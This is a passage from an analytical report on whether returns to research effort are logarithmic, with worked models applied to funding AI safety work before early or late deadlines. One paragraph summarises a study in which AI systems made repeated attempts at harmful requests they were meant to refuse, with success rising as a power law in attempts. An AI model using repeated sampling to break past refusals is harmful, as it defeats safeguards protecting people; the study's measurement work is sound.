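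Cotton-Barratt doubted that this distortion matters much in practice, because fields usually have more open questions as they grow. He could think of few exceptions, such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics. His view seems right for a science with no fixed agenda, but less obviously so for a field with a fixed goal and a deadline, where the list of things to do might get shorter.

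When problems differ in value as well as difficulty, the best-ratio-first rule needs its own condition. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* works it out. Let q be the benefit per dollar of an opportunity, and suppose that the amount of money people can usefully spend at each level of q is proportional to q^(−a), with a above 1. Adding up all the opportunities better than q gives a total proportional to q^(1−a). Turning this around gives

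marginal return after spending E ∝ E^(−1/(a−1)), so s = 1/(a−1).

Returns are logarithmic only if a = 2. With a = 3 the steepness is 1/2, and with a = 1.5 it is 2. The spreadsheet example meets this condition because its problems have equal benefits and difficulties evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. But *Areas of endeavour* supports the best-first rule only by arguing that benefits are less spread out than costs, which doesn't determine the value of a.

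In the discussion under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he still felt drawn to a log-uniform distribution for the difficulty of important breakthroughs. He was less sure about opportunities to fund research, because a funder can find any amount of mediocre research to fund. He added that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may all be about equally good, which would make returns flatter. This doubt has some practical importance because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has cited his model for its default assumption that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic.

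### Rescher's law

Nicholas Rescher had come to his logarithmic law for science decades earlier by a different route. Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, separates information, which he measures roughly by the size of the scientific literature, from knowledge, which is only the important part of it. He takes the importance of a new finding to be the ratio of the information it adds to the information already there. If I is the amount of information and K the amount of knowledge, adding up these ratios gives

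K = ∫ dI/I = log I.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)* states the corollary that when information grows exponentially, knowledge grows only linearly. Rescher also writes that doubling our knowledge takes four times the information, but that doesn't follow from his formula, because doubling log I means squaring I, for example going from 1,000 items to a million.

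This derivation comes close to making returns logarithmic by definition. If a finding counts as less important simply because the literature has grown, returns will look logarithmic whatever researchers do. But a method for preventing a catastrophe would be worth just as much however large the literature was.

Rescher gives a fuller account of the mechanism. At any level of technology, such as a given accuracy of measurement or a given particle energy, scientists can make only a limited number of important findings. They must then move to the next level, which requires far more resources. This resembles the easiest-first rule, except that nature determines the order. The account also depends on the same extra premise, that each level yields a similar number of important findings.

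His growth figures show how much the curve depends on what people count. He estimates that the scientific literature doubles about every 15 years and important results perhaps every 30, and he thinks the most fundamental insights arrive at a constant pace. If effort has grown at the same rate as the literature, important results have risen with the square root of effort and fundamental insights with its logarithm. The steepness is then 0 for papers, 0.5 for important results and 1 for fundamental insights (own calculation). Returns would therefore diminish more slowly in a field that needs many solid, useful results than in one that needs a few deep ones.

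Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the logarithmic law on 19th-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*. The law held except in the early phases, where a square-root law fit better. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reports that later work by economists found a similar pattern, in which exponentially growing numbers of researchers produced steady progress.

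### Do problems differ much in tractability?

In 2022 Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people tend to think. A common way of comparing causes multiplies their importance, tractability and neglectedness to get the value of an extra dollar. Tractability here means the expected share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve, and neglectedness is the reciprocal of the resources already committed.

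Kwa takes 10% per doubling of resources as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle do better than that, and gives the example of starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would more or less solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely find such an opportunity at a worthwhile scale. Most problems under consideration should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. So it is a strong claim that a cause 300 times larger than another is also 100 times less tractable. It requires that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger one.

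Under the log-uniform model, this range reflects how uncertain people are about a problem's difficulty (own calculation). If the difficulty certainly lies between two bounds, a tractability of 10% means that the bounds are ten doublings apart, for example 100 and about 100,000 researcher-years. A tractability of 100% means that people know the difficulty to within a factor of two. A tractability of 1% means that the bounds are a hundred doublings, or 30 orders of magnitude, apart, and hardly anyone is that uncertain. Very low tractability must therefore have another cause, such as a large chance that the problem has no solution, or a level of effort too small to matter. Cotton-Barratt's 30% test also limits how high tractability can be. A factor of ten contains 3.32 doublings, so a log-uniform belief that passes the test gives each doubling at most 30/3.32, or about 9%, before any work starts.

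One reader objected that Kwa had assumed the conclusion by supposing that each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of a problem. Kwa answered that the assumption is about one problem at different levels of funding, while the conclusion is about differences between problems. This fairly answers the charge of circularity but doesn't support the logarithmic curve itself. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that if importance and tractability stay constant while resources grow, total progress must be proportional to the logarithm of resources. Constant tractability and logarithmic returns are the same assumption, so neither can be evidence for the other. The hundredfold range also depends on a separate judgement about what a thousand times the resources could do.

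Another reader raised the case of sub-problems. Suppose a researcher will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, after twenty years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be done by tomorrow" require the same work today and have the same resources. They differ enormously in importance, so their tractabilities must too. Kwa replied that the example assumes we know alignment takes twenty years, and that anyone who knew this would no longer have a logarithmic prior. This answers the example, but it also means that the hundredfold range applies only to problems whose difficulty people know little about, which often excludes small, well-defined pieces of larger problems.

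Logarithmic returns are harder to defend in very neglected fields. A reader who had looked into adaptation to extreme heat found no organisations working on it, so doubling a tiny budget would achieve almost nothing because there was nobody to fund. A similar comment was that going from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed a COVID vaccine, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Kwa's essay already made an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation, but the obstacle in the heat case is a shortage of institutions, and in the vaccine case it is a known minimum cost. Both obstacles matter for timing, because a young safety field may lack institutions, and an early deadline would arrive before it had built them.

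### Is reducing an existential risk one problem or many?

Cotton-Barratt recommended the single-problem model for any field in which one discovery might be worth much more than all the rest, and thought a hybrid of the two models might be even better. It is unclear whether AI safety is such a field. A reader discussing Kwa's essay estimated that researchers had put at least 100,000 hours into alignment (20 people working 20 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over five years) without agreeing on a solution, though they had made progress in reducing the risk from some systems. The reader also suggested that alignment might not be one problem, and that nobody had yet posed it rigorously.

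If the research is a single threshold problem, the case for logarithmic returns holds only while people don't know how hard the problem is, and a partial result gives no protection. If it is many problems whose benefits add up, returns can stay logarithmic even when people know a lot about each one. Funders could then also use past results to estimate future returns. If the last doubling of effort solved ten problems of average value, the next should solve about ten more.

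For timing, though, the number of problems matters less than how their solutions combine. Cotton-Barratt's model adds the benefits, as if each solved problem removed a fixed amount of risk. But solutions might act as layers of defence, each removing a fraction of the risk the others leave. Or safety might require every solution, so that one unsolved problem is enough for disaster.

A calculation made for this report compares these cases. Suppose the field will have done 250 researcher-years of work by an early deadline or 1,000 by a late one. If the benefits add up and returns are logarithmic, an extra researcher-year is worth 1,000/250, or 4, times as much in the early case. Suppose instead that each doubling of effort adds enough layers to remove a fifth of the remaining risk. Effort doubles twice between the early deadline and the late one, so 0.8², or 64%, as much risk remains at the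 late deadline, and another doubling takes four times as many researcher-years. An extra researcher-year is then worth 4/0.64, or 6.25, times as much in the early case. If each doubling halves the remaining risk, it is worth 4/0.25, or 16, times as much.

In the last case, safety requires n discoveries, each with an independent difficulty that is log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Separate teams pursue them with equal effort, so each discovery gets 250 researcher-years by the early deadline or 1,000 by the late one. If each team succeeds with probability F, they all succeed with probability F^n. The marginal return is the slope of F^n, which is proportional to F^(n−1)/E, where E is the effort on each discovery. F is ln(25)/ln(10,000), or 0.35, at 250 researcher-years and 0.5 at 1,000. The early advantage is therefore 4 × (0.35/0.5)^(n−1).

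| How solutions combine | Value of an extra researcher-year, early deadline relative to late |
|---|---|
| One threshold problem, or many whose benefits add up | 4 |
| Layers: each doubling of effort removes a fifth of the remaining risk | 6.25 |
| Layers: each doubling of effort halves the remaining risk | 16 |
| Two discoveries, both necessary | 2.8 |
| Five discoveries, all necessary | just under 1 |

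When five discoveries are all necessary, the reason to favour the early deadline disappears, even though the returns on each discovery are logarithmic. An extra year of early work is likely to be wasted, because some other team will probably fail. This result assumes that the difficulties of the five discoveries are independent. If the same insight would make all five discoveries possible, they amount to one threshold problem and the advantage goes back to 4.

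## The case for other returns curves

Someone who knows what kind of work a problem needs may have good reason to reject the logarithmic curve, even if they can't say how much work there will be. Repetitive jobs are the clearest case. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard. The best solution is to pay people to haul it away, and the cost is roughly proportional to the amount they remove. If the whole job takes T units of effort, then

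share of the job done by effort E = E/T

marginal return = 1/T.

When a problem's marginal return is the same at every level of effort, the steepness is 0. Kwa leaves neglectedness out of comparisons between causes for such problems, since the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves hardly depends on how much others have spent.

Crowding limits how fast people can work, but it doesn't make returns to cumulative effort diminish. One reader objected that returns must diminish because only so many trucks and people fit in a backyard. Over a longer period, though, the hundredth truckload costs about as much as the first, so crowding is a reason to spread the work over more years.

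The returns are linear because each truckload is worth something by itself. Cotton-Barratt's example of predictable work is proofreading, where it is easier to estimate the effort needed for a 100,000-word book than for a single page, because the differences between pages average out. If each corrected page has some value, returns are linear. If the book is worthless until somebody has checked the last page, all the value arrives at once, even though the effort is just as predictable. Similarly, if one careless AI company is enough to cause a catastrophe, a safety measure that every company must adopt has no value until the last one adopts it.

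For a problem with an unknown threshold, returns are linear only under a belief like Ben's, that the difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 researcher-years. This belief puts 90% of the probability between 100 and 1,000, so Ben is quite confident about the order of magnitude, even though his belief may look like ignorance.

### Luck at a known rate

Returns are also nearly linear, at first, when every unit of effort has the same known chance k of success:

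chance of success by effort E = 1 − e^(−kE)

marginal return = ke^(−kE)

The steepness of this curve, meaning the percentage fall in the marginal return when effort rises by 1%, is kE (own calculation: the logarithm of the marginal return is ln k − kE, and its slope against ln E is −kE). Because the steepness changes with effort, the curve isn't a power law. Suppose a laboratory tests chemical compounds and knows from long experience to expect one success per 1,000 researcher-years. Between 50 and 200 researcher-years, its marginal return falls by a factor of e^(0.2 − 0.05), or 1.16, compared with 4 under logarithmic returns. The steepness reaches 1 at 1,000 researcher-years, when the chance of success is 63%, and keeps rising.

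This only works if the laboratory knows its rate, k. If k is uncertain, the chance of continued failure is an average of many exponential curves, which has a different shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) measured this effect in AI systems that made repeated attempts at the same task. The tasks included 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that the systems were supposed to refuse. The chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem or request, but the average over all of them fell as a power law, because some had extremely low success rates and these dominated the average after many attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, didn't have these very low success rates on the harmful requests, and its average didn't follow a power law.

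A single research problem has only one success rate, k, but someone who doesn't know it must average over its possible values in the same way. If the probability that k lies below some small value is proportional to that value to the power α, then the chance of not having succeeded by effort E falls as E^(−α), and the steepness is 1 + α (own calculation). Ord's model with a uniform belief about k is the case α = 1. Near-linear returns are therefore a good assumption when the success rate of a search is known, but not when nobody has carried out the search before.

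### A minimum that people can see

Cotton-Barratt gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccine in a comment on Kwa's essay. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine for it, but it was already obvious that a second million dollars would achieve almost nothing, since $2 million couldn't cover distribution to billions of people. He described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can abandon once they understand the structure of the problem.

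He added that early work is often valuable because it attracts later spending, which might restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. This effect was weak for COVID, because governments and companies were clearly going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the early work achieved.

Only the total effort by the deadline matters in the threshold model, so the first million dollars is worth no less than the last even if the returns curve is S-shaped. An S-shaped curve does imply that a small total achieves little, so work aimed at a particular deadline is wasted if the total can't reach the minimum in time.

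Cotton-Barratt had already described two ways in which a known bound spoils the logarithmic approximation. In the first, the problem combines a task of radically unknown difficulty with a predictable task of difficulty 1,000. Let the unknown part be log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier worked example, so that the width w is 9.21 (the range and the results are this report's own). The chance of success by E is the chance that the unknown part needs no more than E − 1,000:

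chance of success by effort E = ln((E − 1,000)/10) / 9.21

marginal return = 1 / (9.21 × (E − 1,000))

steepness = E / (E − 1,000)

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Marginal return | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0 | |
| 1,100 | 25% | 0.109 points | 11 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.0109 points | 2 |
| 11,000 | 75% | 0.00109 points | 1.1 |

The first 1,010 researcher-years add nothing to the chance of success, and the next 90 add a quarter of the total. Far above the minimum, returns are close to logarithmic again. A group choosing between a deadline at 500 researcher-years and one at 2,000 should ignore the first. But if the early deadline is at 1,100, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much there as at 2,000, although total effort less than doubles between them. A known minimum can therefore favour either deadline, depending on whether the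 early one falls below or above the minimum.

Cotton-Barratt's other case is a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years. People are unsure only whether a quicker way exists. Suppose they give a quicker way a 60% chance, spread log-uniformly from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years (this report's figures). Each factor of ten in effort then adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and reaching 100,000 adds the remaining 40. The last 100 researcher-years therefore add about 40 points, whereas the chance of a quicker way alone would add 100 × 0.6/(9.21 × 100,000), or 0.0065 points. A funder who could get the field to 100,000 has a strong reason to prepare for the late deadline, while one who could only get it to 50,000 can treat returns as logarithmic.

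The minimum requirement can be a change in regulations rather than a sum of money. Another reader of Kwa's essay imagined a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China that foreigners couldn't fund because of Chinese regulations. Doubling the budget would achieve nothing until the rules changed. Cook and Corlouer's model of AI safety spending uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a hard minimum, which suits a funder who expects small programmes to achieve little but can't say exactly how large a programme needs to be.

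### Power laws on either side of logarithmic

A power law has a marginal return proportional to E^(−s) over the whole range that matters. Anyone can work out their own s by comparing neighbouring factor-of-ten bands of difficulty. Adding up the marginal returns from E to 10E gives a total proportional to E^(1−s), so moving up one band multiplies the probability by

r = 10^(1−s), which gives s = 1 − log₁₀ r.

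If all the tenfold bands are equally likely, s is 1. If each is about three times as likely as the band below it, s is 0.5, and if each is about a third as likely, s is 1.5. With s = 0.5 and a range from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, the four bands hold 2%, 7%, 22% and 69% of the probability, from lowest to highest (own calculation). With s = 1.5, these percentages are reversed. The shallow curve (s = 0.5) therefore suits people who suspect that the problem is near the hard end of the plausible range, and the steep curve (s = 1.5) suits people who suspect it is near the easy end.

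A power law can also come from the way people search for ideas. The essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* examines how much a plan improves if someone thinks longer without gathering new data. One method is to generate many proposals and keep the best. If the quality of proposals isn't heavy-tailed, the expected quality of the best one grows at most logarithmically with the number of proposals, n, even if the person choosing always identifies it correctly. If quality follows a bell curve, it grows only as the square root of ln n. This is slower than logarithmic growth, but the difference is tiny in practice. The steepness is 1 + 1/(2 ln n), or 1.07 after 1,000 proposals (own calculation).

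Returns can be much better if the quality of proposals is heavy-tailed. If the chance that a proposal's quality exceeds q falls as q^(−a), with a above 1, the expected best of n proposals grows as n^(1/a), and the steepness is 1 − 1/a, or 0.5 when a = 2. According to the essay, people must also be able to recognise the best proposals in advance. That seems hard in a new field where nobody agrees on what a solution would look like.

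The essay also describes a case where progress has a ceiling. If each line of inquiry is half as promising as the one before, and people follow the best first, the combined value approaches twice the value of the first line as they pursue more. Over the first few lines this looks much like logarithmic progress, so people in the early years of a field would have trouble telling the two apart.

An exchange about Kwa's essay gives a more everyday reason for steep returns. The participants discussed a high-school student who has worked on a problem for 100 hours without success. One argued that the next 100 hours should have more than a 1% chance of success, since the student might find a trick, and that going below 3% would take strong evidence. The other replied that less than 1% was reasonable, because a student who couldn't learn new material would already have tried every tool they had.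 They agreed that a lot depends on whether the student can learn, but not on which kind of student real research resembles. Returns are steep for a solver with a fixed set of tools, who will either succeed fairly soon or probably not at all. A solver who keeps acquiring tools has a reason to expect success at much higher levels of effort too.

### How growth models connect safety effort to risk

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, used a power law in a model of the whole economy. One part of the economy makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, which include pollution control, nuclear treaties and containment in laboratories. The hazard rate, the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, rises with total consumption, C, and falls with total safety goods, H:

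hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Every doubling of H multiplies the hazard by 2^(−β), however large H already is, just as in the layers of defence in the previous section. With β = 1, each doubling halves the hazard. The marginal reduction in hazard is proportional to H^(−(1+β)), so the steepness is 1 + β. Returns are therefore always steeper than logarithmic, but they approach logarithmic as β approaches zero.

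If a society always spends the same share on safety, so that consumption and safety grow in proportion, growth lowers the hazard when ε is smaller than β and raises it when ε is larger. In the second case, the society has to shift resources towards safety to survive. Aschenbrenner found that if ε exceeds β by too much and the returns to research diminish too quickly, a catastrophe is unavoidable in the long run.

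H is the current output of safety goods, so β isn't the return to cumulative research. The model does contain such a return, which the following calculation (this report's own) works out for a simple case. Let B be the stock of safety ideas, and suppose each researcher-year adds B^φ new ones, with φ below 1. Then dB/dE = B^φ. Starting from a small stock, this gives B^(1−φ) = (1 − φ)E, so B is proportional to E^(1/(1−φ)). If a fixed workforce produces safety goods in proportion to B^a, then

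hazard rate ∝ E^(−aβ/(1−φ)), and s = 1 + aβ/(1−φ).

With a = 1 and β = 0.5, the steepness is 1.5 when old ideas don't help researchers find new ones (φ = 0), and 2 when they help a good deal (φ = 0.5). Returns diminish more steeply when research is more productive because each doubling of effort removes more of the danger and leaves less for later researchers to remove.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, simplified the risk function. The level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a share c of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous methods of production:

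hazard rate = constant × A^m × c^β

Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds to consumption. Better technology raises the hazard if c stays the same. But society can hold its consumption C = Ac fixed and put all further growth into safety, which makes the hazard proportional to A^(m−β). Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than m, so this policy lowers the hazard as technology improves. They also assume that β is above 1, which means that the first 1% of consumption given up for safety does more good than the second. If β were 1, each percentage point would do the same good, and returns would be linear.

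As evidence that β is above 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and Thornley that spending $400 billion well over ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. This multiplies the risk by about 0.946. World consumption over the decade has a present value of about $626 trillion, so the spending multiplies consumption by 0.99936. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by that of the second gives a β of at least about 87. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that β must exceed 1 over some range even if the estimate is wrong by three orders of magnitude. The margin for error seems smaller than that. The 5.4% cut in risk is about 85 times the 0.064% cut in consumption, so the argument fails if the true benefit is less than about 1/85 of the estimate (own calculation).

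With β = 87, the hazard halves once society gives up 1 − 0.5^(1/87), or 0.8%, of its consumption (own calculation). The curve is nearly linear for small budgets, because the marginal return drops by only 8% over the first 0.1% of consumption given up (0.999^86 = 0.92). It is never close to logarithmic over a wide range of spending, because such a large β makes it almost exponential in the share given up.

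An appendix to the same paper gives a reason why risk might fall exponentially. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk, which society can reduce by adding safeguards. Every safeguard has the same chance of failing, independently of the rest, so each one multiplies the remaining risk by the same factor. The assumption of independence is the weak point. If many safeguards could share a flaw, or if nobody knows how often they fail, people have to average over different failure rates, which can turn the exponential curve into a power law, as it did for the AI systems with repeated attempts.

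*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) combines an exponential with a square root. As in Gan's earlier model, each fixed addition to safety knowledge cuts the hazard by the same proportion. Half of the learning comes from studying models the company has already released and needs no dedicated computing power. The other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. In Gan's main scenario, a company with a 5% share takes about 8.0 months to learn enough to halve the hazard at any given level of capability and pace of progress. With a 14.8% share, it takes about 5.9 months (own calculation, from ln 2/0.0861 and ln 2/(0.0861 × 1.36)). Nearly tripling the share shortens this time by about a quarter. The actual hazard doesn't halve on that schedule, because the danger also grows as the models become more capable.

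The two curves have opposite effects on the steepness. Over a fixed period, the learning that depends on dedicated computing power, E, can be written as S = b√E. Counting only this learning, the remaining hazard is proportional to e^(−b√E) and the marginal return is proportional to E^(−1/2) × e^(−b√E), so the steepness is (1 + S)/2 (own calculation). The steepness starts at 0.5 and reaches 2 when this learning has removed 95% of the hazard. It passes 1, the value for logarithmic returns, when 63% of the hazard has been removed, so returns are shallower than logarithmic before that point and steeper after it.

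None of these papers offers much evidence about how productive safety research is. Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as consequences of that example's judgements, not as estimates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their main risk function for clarity, and they study how the speed of growth affects existential risk. The 2025 version of their *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high. Their work does show that economists who model safety effort as a continuous reduction in risk tend to get curves that aren't logarithmic.

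### How steepness depends on the width of a belief

For a single problem with a threshold, one family of beliefs produces near-linear, S-shaped, logarithmic and steep returns. It is the lognormal distribution, the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that Dickens used. Let M be the median difficulty and σ the standard deviation of ln D. A σ of 2.3 means that one standard deviation is a factor of ten, since ln 10 = 2.303, and a σ of 1 means that it is a factor of 2.7. The derivation below is this report's own. The marginal return is the density of the distribution:

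f(E) = exp(−(ln(E/M))² / (2σ²)) / (Eσ√(2π))

Taking logarithms gives

ln f(E) = −ln E − (ln(E/M))² / (2σ²) + constant.

The steepness is the slope of this expression against ln E, with the sign changed:

s = 1 + ln(E/M)/σ²

At the median, ln(E/M) is zero, so returns are exactly logarithmic. They diminish more slowly below the median and faster above it. The steepness falls to zero at E = M × e^(−σ²), where the chance of success equals the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is more than σ below the mean. At lower levels of effort the steepness is negative, so each researcher-year is worth more than the last.

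| σ | s at a tenth of the median | s at the median | s at ten times the median | Returns increase until effort reaches | Chance of success at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.26 | 1/8,100 of the median | 0.1% |
| 2.3 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.43 | 1/200 of the median | 1% |
| 1 | −1.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 37% of the median | 16% |

The first row is roughly the narrowest bell curve that passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, and its returns are fairly close to logarithmic across a hundredfold range of effort. With σ = 1, someone is 95% sure that the difficulty is within a factor of seven of their central estimate. That is a lot of uncertainty for ordinary project planning, but the returns curve is strongly S-shaped.

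To see the effect on a decision, take a median of 1,000 researcher-years, an early deadline at 100 and a late one at 400. Logarithmic returns make an extra researcher-year worth 4 times as much in the early case. Under the lognormal belief, the factor is

4 × exp(((ln 0.4)² − (ln 0.1)²) / (2σ²)) = 4 × exp(−2.23/σ²).

The ratio of the early researcher-year's value to the late one's is 2.6 for σ = 2.3 and 0.43 for σ = 1, so the person with the narrower belief should value the late year more than twice as highly as the early one. If the deadlines arrive at 2,500 and 10,000 instead, the sign in the exponent changes, and the ratio becomes 6.1 for σ = 2.3 and 37 for σ = 1.

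M must be the median that people would have given before any work began. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, someone whose original median was 1,000 (with σ = 2.3) has an updated median of about 4,700, the 75th percentile of their original distribution. Using 4,700 in the formula would give a steepness of 0.71 at the present level of effort, instead of the correct value of 1. The mistake is easy to make because, in a field that hasn't succeeded, the effort spent so far is always below the updated median.

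People who disagree about the returns curve for a problem like this are therefore disagreeing about how wide the uncertainty is and where effort will stand relative to the original median, which are both easier to discuss than the choice of a curve. A reader of Kwa's essay estimated that one student would need 10 hours for a very long multiplication, 100 for a typical olympiad question, 3,000 for a typical research question and over 100,000 for one far ahead of its time. If a student knows only that a problem is in mathematics and is 95% sure that it will take between 10 and 100,000 hours, σ is ln(10,000)/(2 × 1.96), or about 2.35. Recognising it as an olympiad question could easily reduce σ to 1. The same problem can thus have nearly logarithmic returns for a novice and S-shaped returns for an expert.

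The formula doesn't cover cases where a hard minimum or a guaranteed slow method puts a corner or a jump in the curve, because no bell curve reproduces these. A person with two quite different methods in mind may also need two bell curves.

### Logarithmic returns as a default

Defenders of the logarithmic curve can accept all of this. Cotton-Barratt recommends the curve when he wants a quick answer or doesn't know how to settle the further questions. He considers it an advantage that people can use the curve without knowing how far through a field they are, but warns that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

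The lognormal formula gives the default some mathematical support. Suppose a researcher would have σ = 1 if she knew which method was going to work, but not knowing makes the median itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If both uncertainties are bell curves on the logarithmic scale, their variances add up to 1 + 5.3 = 6.3. The steepness at a tenth of the overall median is then 1 − 2.3/6.3, or 0.63, instead of the −1.3 that σ = 1 gives (own calculation). Uncertainty about where effort stands relative to the median therefore brings returns closer to logarithmic, so a critic who proposes an S-shaped curve has to be fairly sure where the steep part is.

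"Roughly logarithmic" covers a wide range of curves. Kwa treats a belief about difficulty as log-uniform if, over the main part of the distribution, the probability changes by no more than a factor of about 1.5 from one doubling of difficulty to the next. This allows any steepness between 0.42 and 1.58, since log₂ 1.5 = 0.58. If a late deadline has four times the effort of an early one, the early advantage could then be anything from 1.8 to 9 (own calculation). A lognormal belief with σ = 2.3 meets Kwa's condition within a factor of 22 of the median, while one with σ = 1 meets it only within a factor of 1.8.

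The logarithmic default is also less neutral than it appears for a neglected problem. If a funder believes that the world will have done far less work by the deadline than the problem probably needs, that belief implies that effort will be below the median. Unless the funder expects the problem to be unusually easy, the appropriate steepness is then below 1, and the logarithmic curve overstates the case for preparing for an early deadline.

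## Whether the record of research fits logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating the Pareto model's shape parameter, α, from a broad class of solved problems. Mathematical conjectures are convenient for this because there is usually a record of when someone posed a conjecture and when someone proved or refuted it.

### How long conjectures stay open

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study of this kind by AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence about the future of AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimator to find the fraction of conjectures still open at each age. For each age, this method calculates the share of open conjectures that stayed open, then multiplies the shares up to that age together. A conjecture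 that is open today counts as evidence for the years it has lasted so far.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On such a curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance (ln 2/117) of being resolved each year, whether it was posed last week or two centuries ago.

This is a finding about time, and a returns curve needs effort. The conversion below is an own calculation. Suppose mathematicians spend R researcher-years on a conjecture in its first year, and the annual amount grows at rate g. After t years,

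E = (R/g)(e^(gt) − 1), so e^(gt) = 1 + gE/R.

The chance that the conjecture is still open is e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2/117. Since e^(−λt) is e^(gt) raised to the power −λ/g,

chance that difficulty exceeds E = (1 + gE/R)^(−α), with α = λ/g = (ln 2/117)/g.

When E is much larger than R/g, the 1 is negligible and this is approximately the Pareto distribution. If effort grows by 3% a year, α is 0.0059/0.03, or about 0.2. Each doubling of effort then solves 1 − 2^(−0.2), or 13%, of the remaining conjectures, close to the 10% per doubling that Kwa took as a baseline.

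The 3% growth rate is an assumption. Rescher's estimate that the scientific literature doubles every 15 years implies a rate of 4.6% if effort on a conjecture grows as fast as the literature. But new conjectures compete with old ones for attention, so effort on a given conjecture could well grow more slowly.

| Yearly growth in effort on a conjecture | α | Share of the remainder solved per doubling | Steepness (1 + α) | Early advantage if the late deadline has four times the effort |
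|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 34% | 1.59 | 9.1 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 13% | 1.20 | 5.3 |
| 4.6% | 0.13 | 8.5% | 1.13 | 4.8 |

Exactly logarithmic returns would give an early advantage of 4, so the two faster growth rates produce something close to the logarithmic curve. If effort on each conjecture didn't grow at all, the same data would fit success by luck at a known rate, with nearly constant returns at first. Distinguishing between these cases from the survival curve requires independent evidence about effort.

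The approximation is also poor for young problems. The exact steepness is (1 + α)(1 − e^(−gt)), which for g = 3% is 0.3 after ten years and reaches 1 after about sixty. It starts low because annual effort barely grows in the first decade, so a constant chance per year is nearly a constant chance per researcher-year.

Only the oldest conjectures could distinguish this exponential curve from the one that exactly logarithmic returns would produce. If effort grew exponentially and returns were logarithmic, the same number of conjectures from each generation would be solved every year, and the survival curve would be a straight line. A line that reaches 50% at 117 years stays within about 4 percentage points of the exponential until then, but at 200 years it has 15% of conjectures still open, compared with 31% for the exponential (own calculation). Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the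 curve contain few data points. The fit also leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle its value of zero.

Bergal lists other biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. Conjectures that were especially hard to solve may be more notable, which would make the half-life look too long.

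The problems of Paul Erdős suggest that the second bias is substantial. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in August 2026 an online database of them held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. At a half-life of 117 years, solving that share would take 105 years (own calculation: 117 × log₂(1,217/652)). Hardly any of the problems are that old, since Erdős was only 18 in 1931, 95 years before the count. Mathematicians have therefore solved them faster than the famous conjectures on Wikipedia, though AI helped with some. If a half-life of 60 years is closer to the truth for ordinary conjectures, α at 3% growth is 0.39 and the steepness is about 1.4.

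### Drugs, computer chips and the choice of units

The conjecture data describe how difficulty varies between individual problems, with every solution counted equally. Drug discovery tests Cotton-Barratt's other claim, that a whole field's output should look logarithmic even in hindsight.

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell about a hundredfold. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while spending per drug grew. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, explains that the trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards, because research tools such as DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper or better over the same years.

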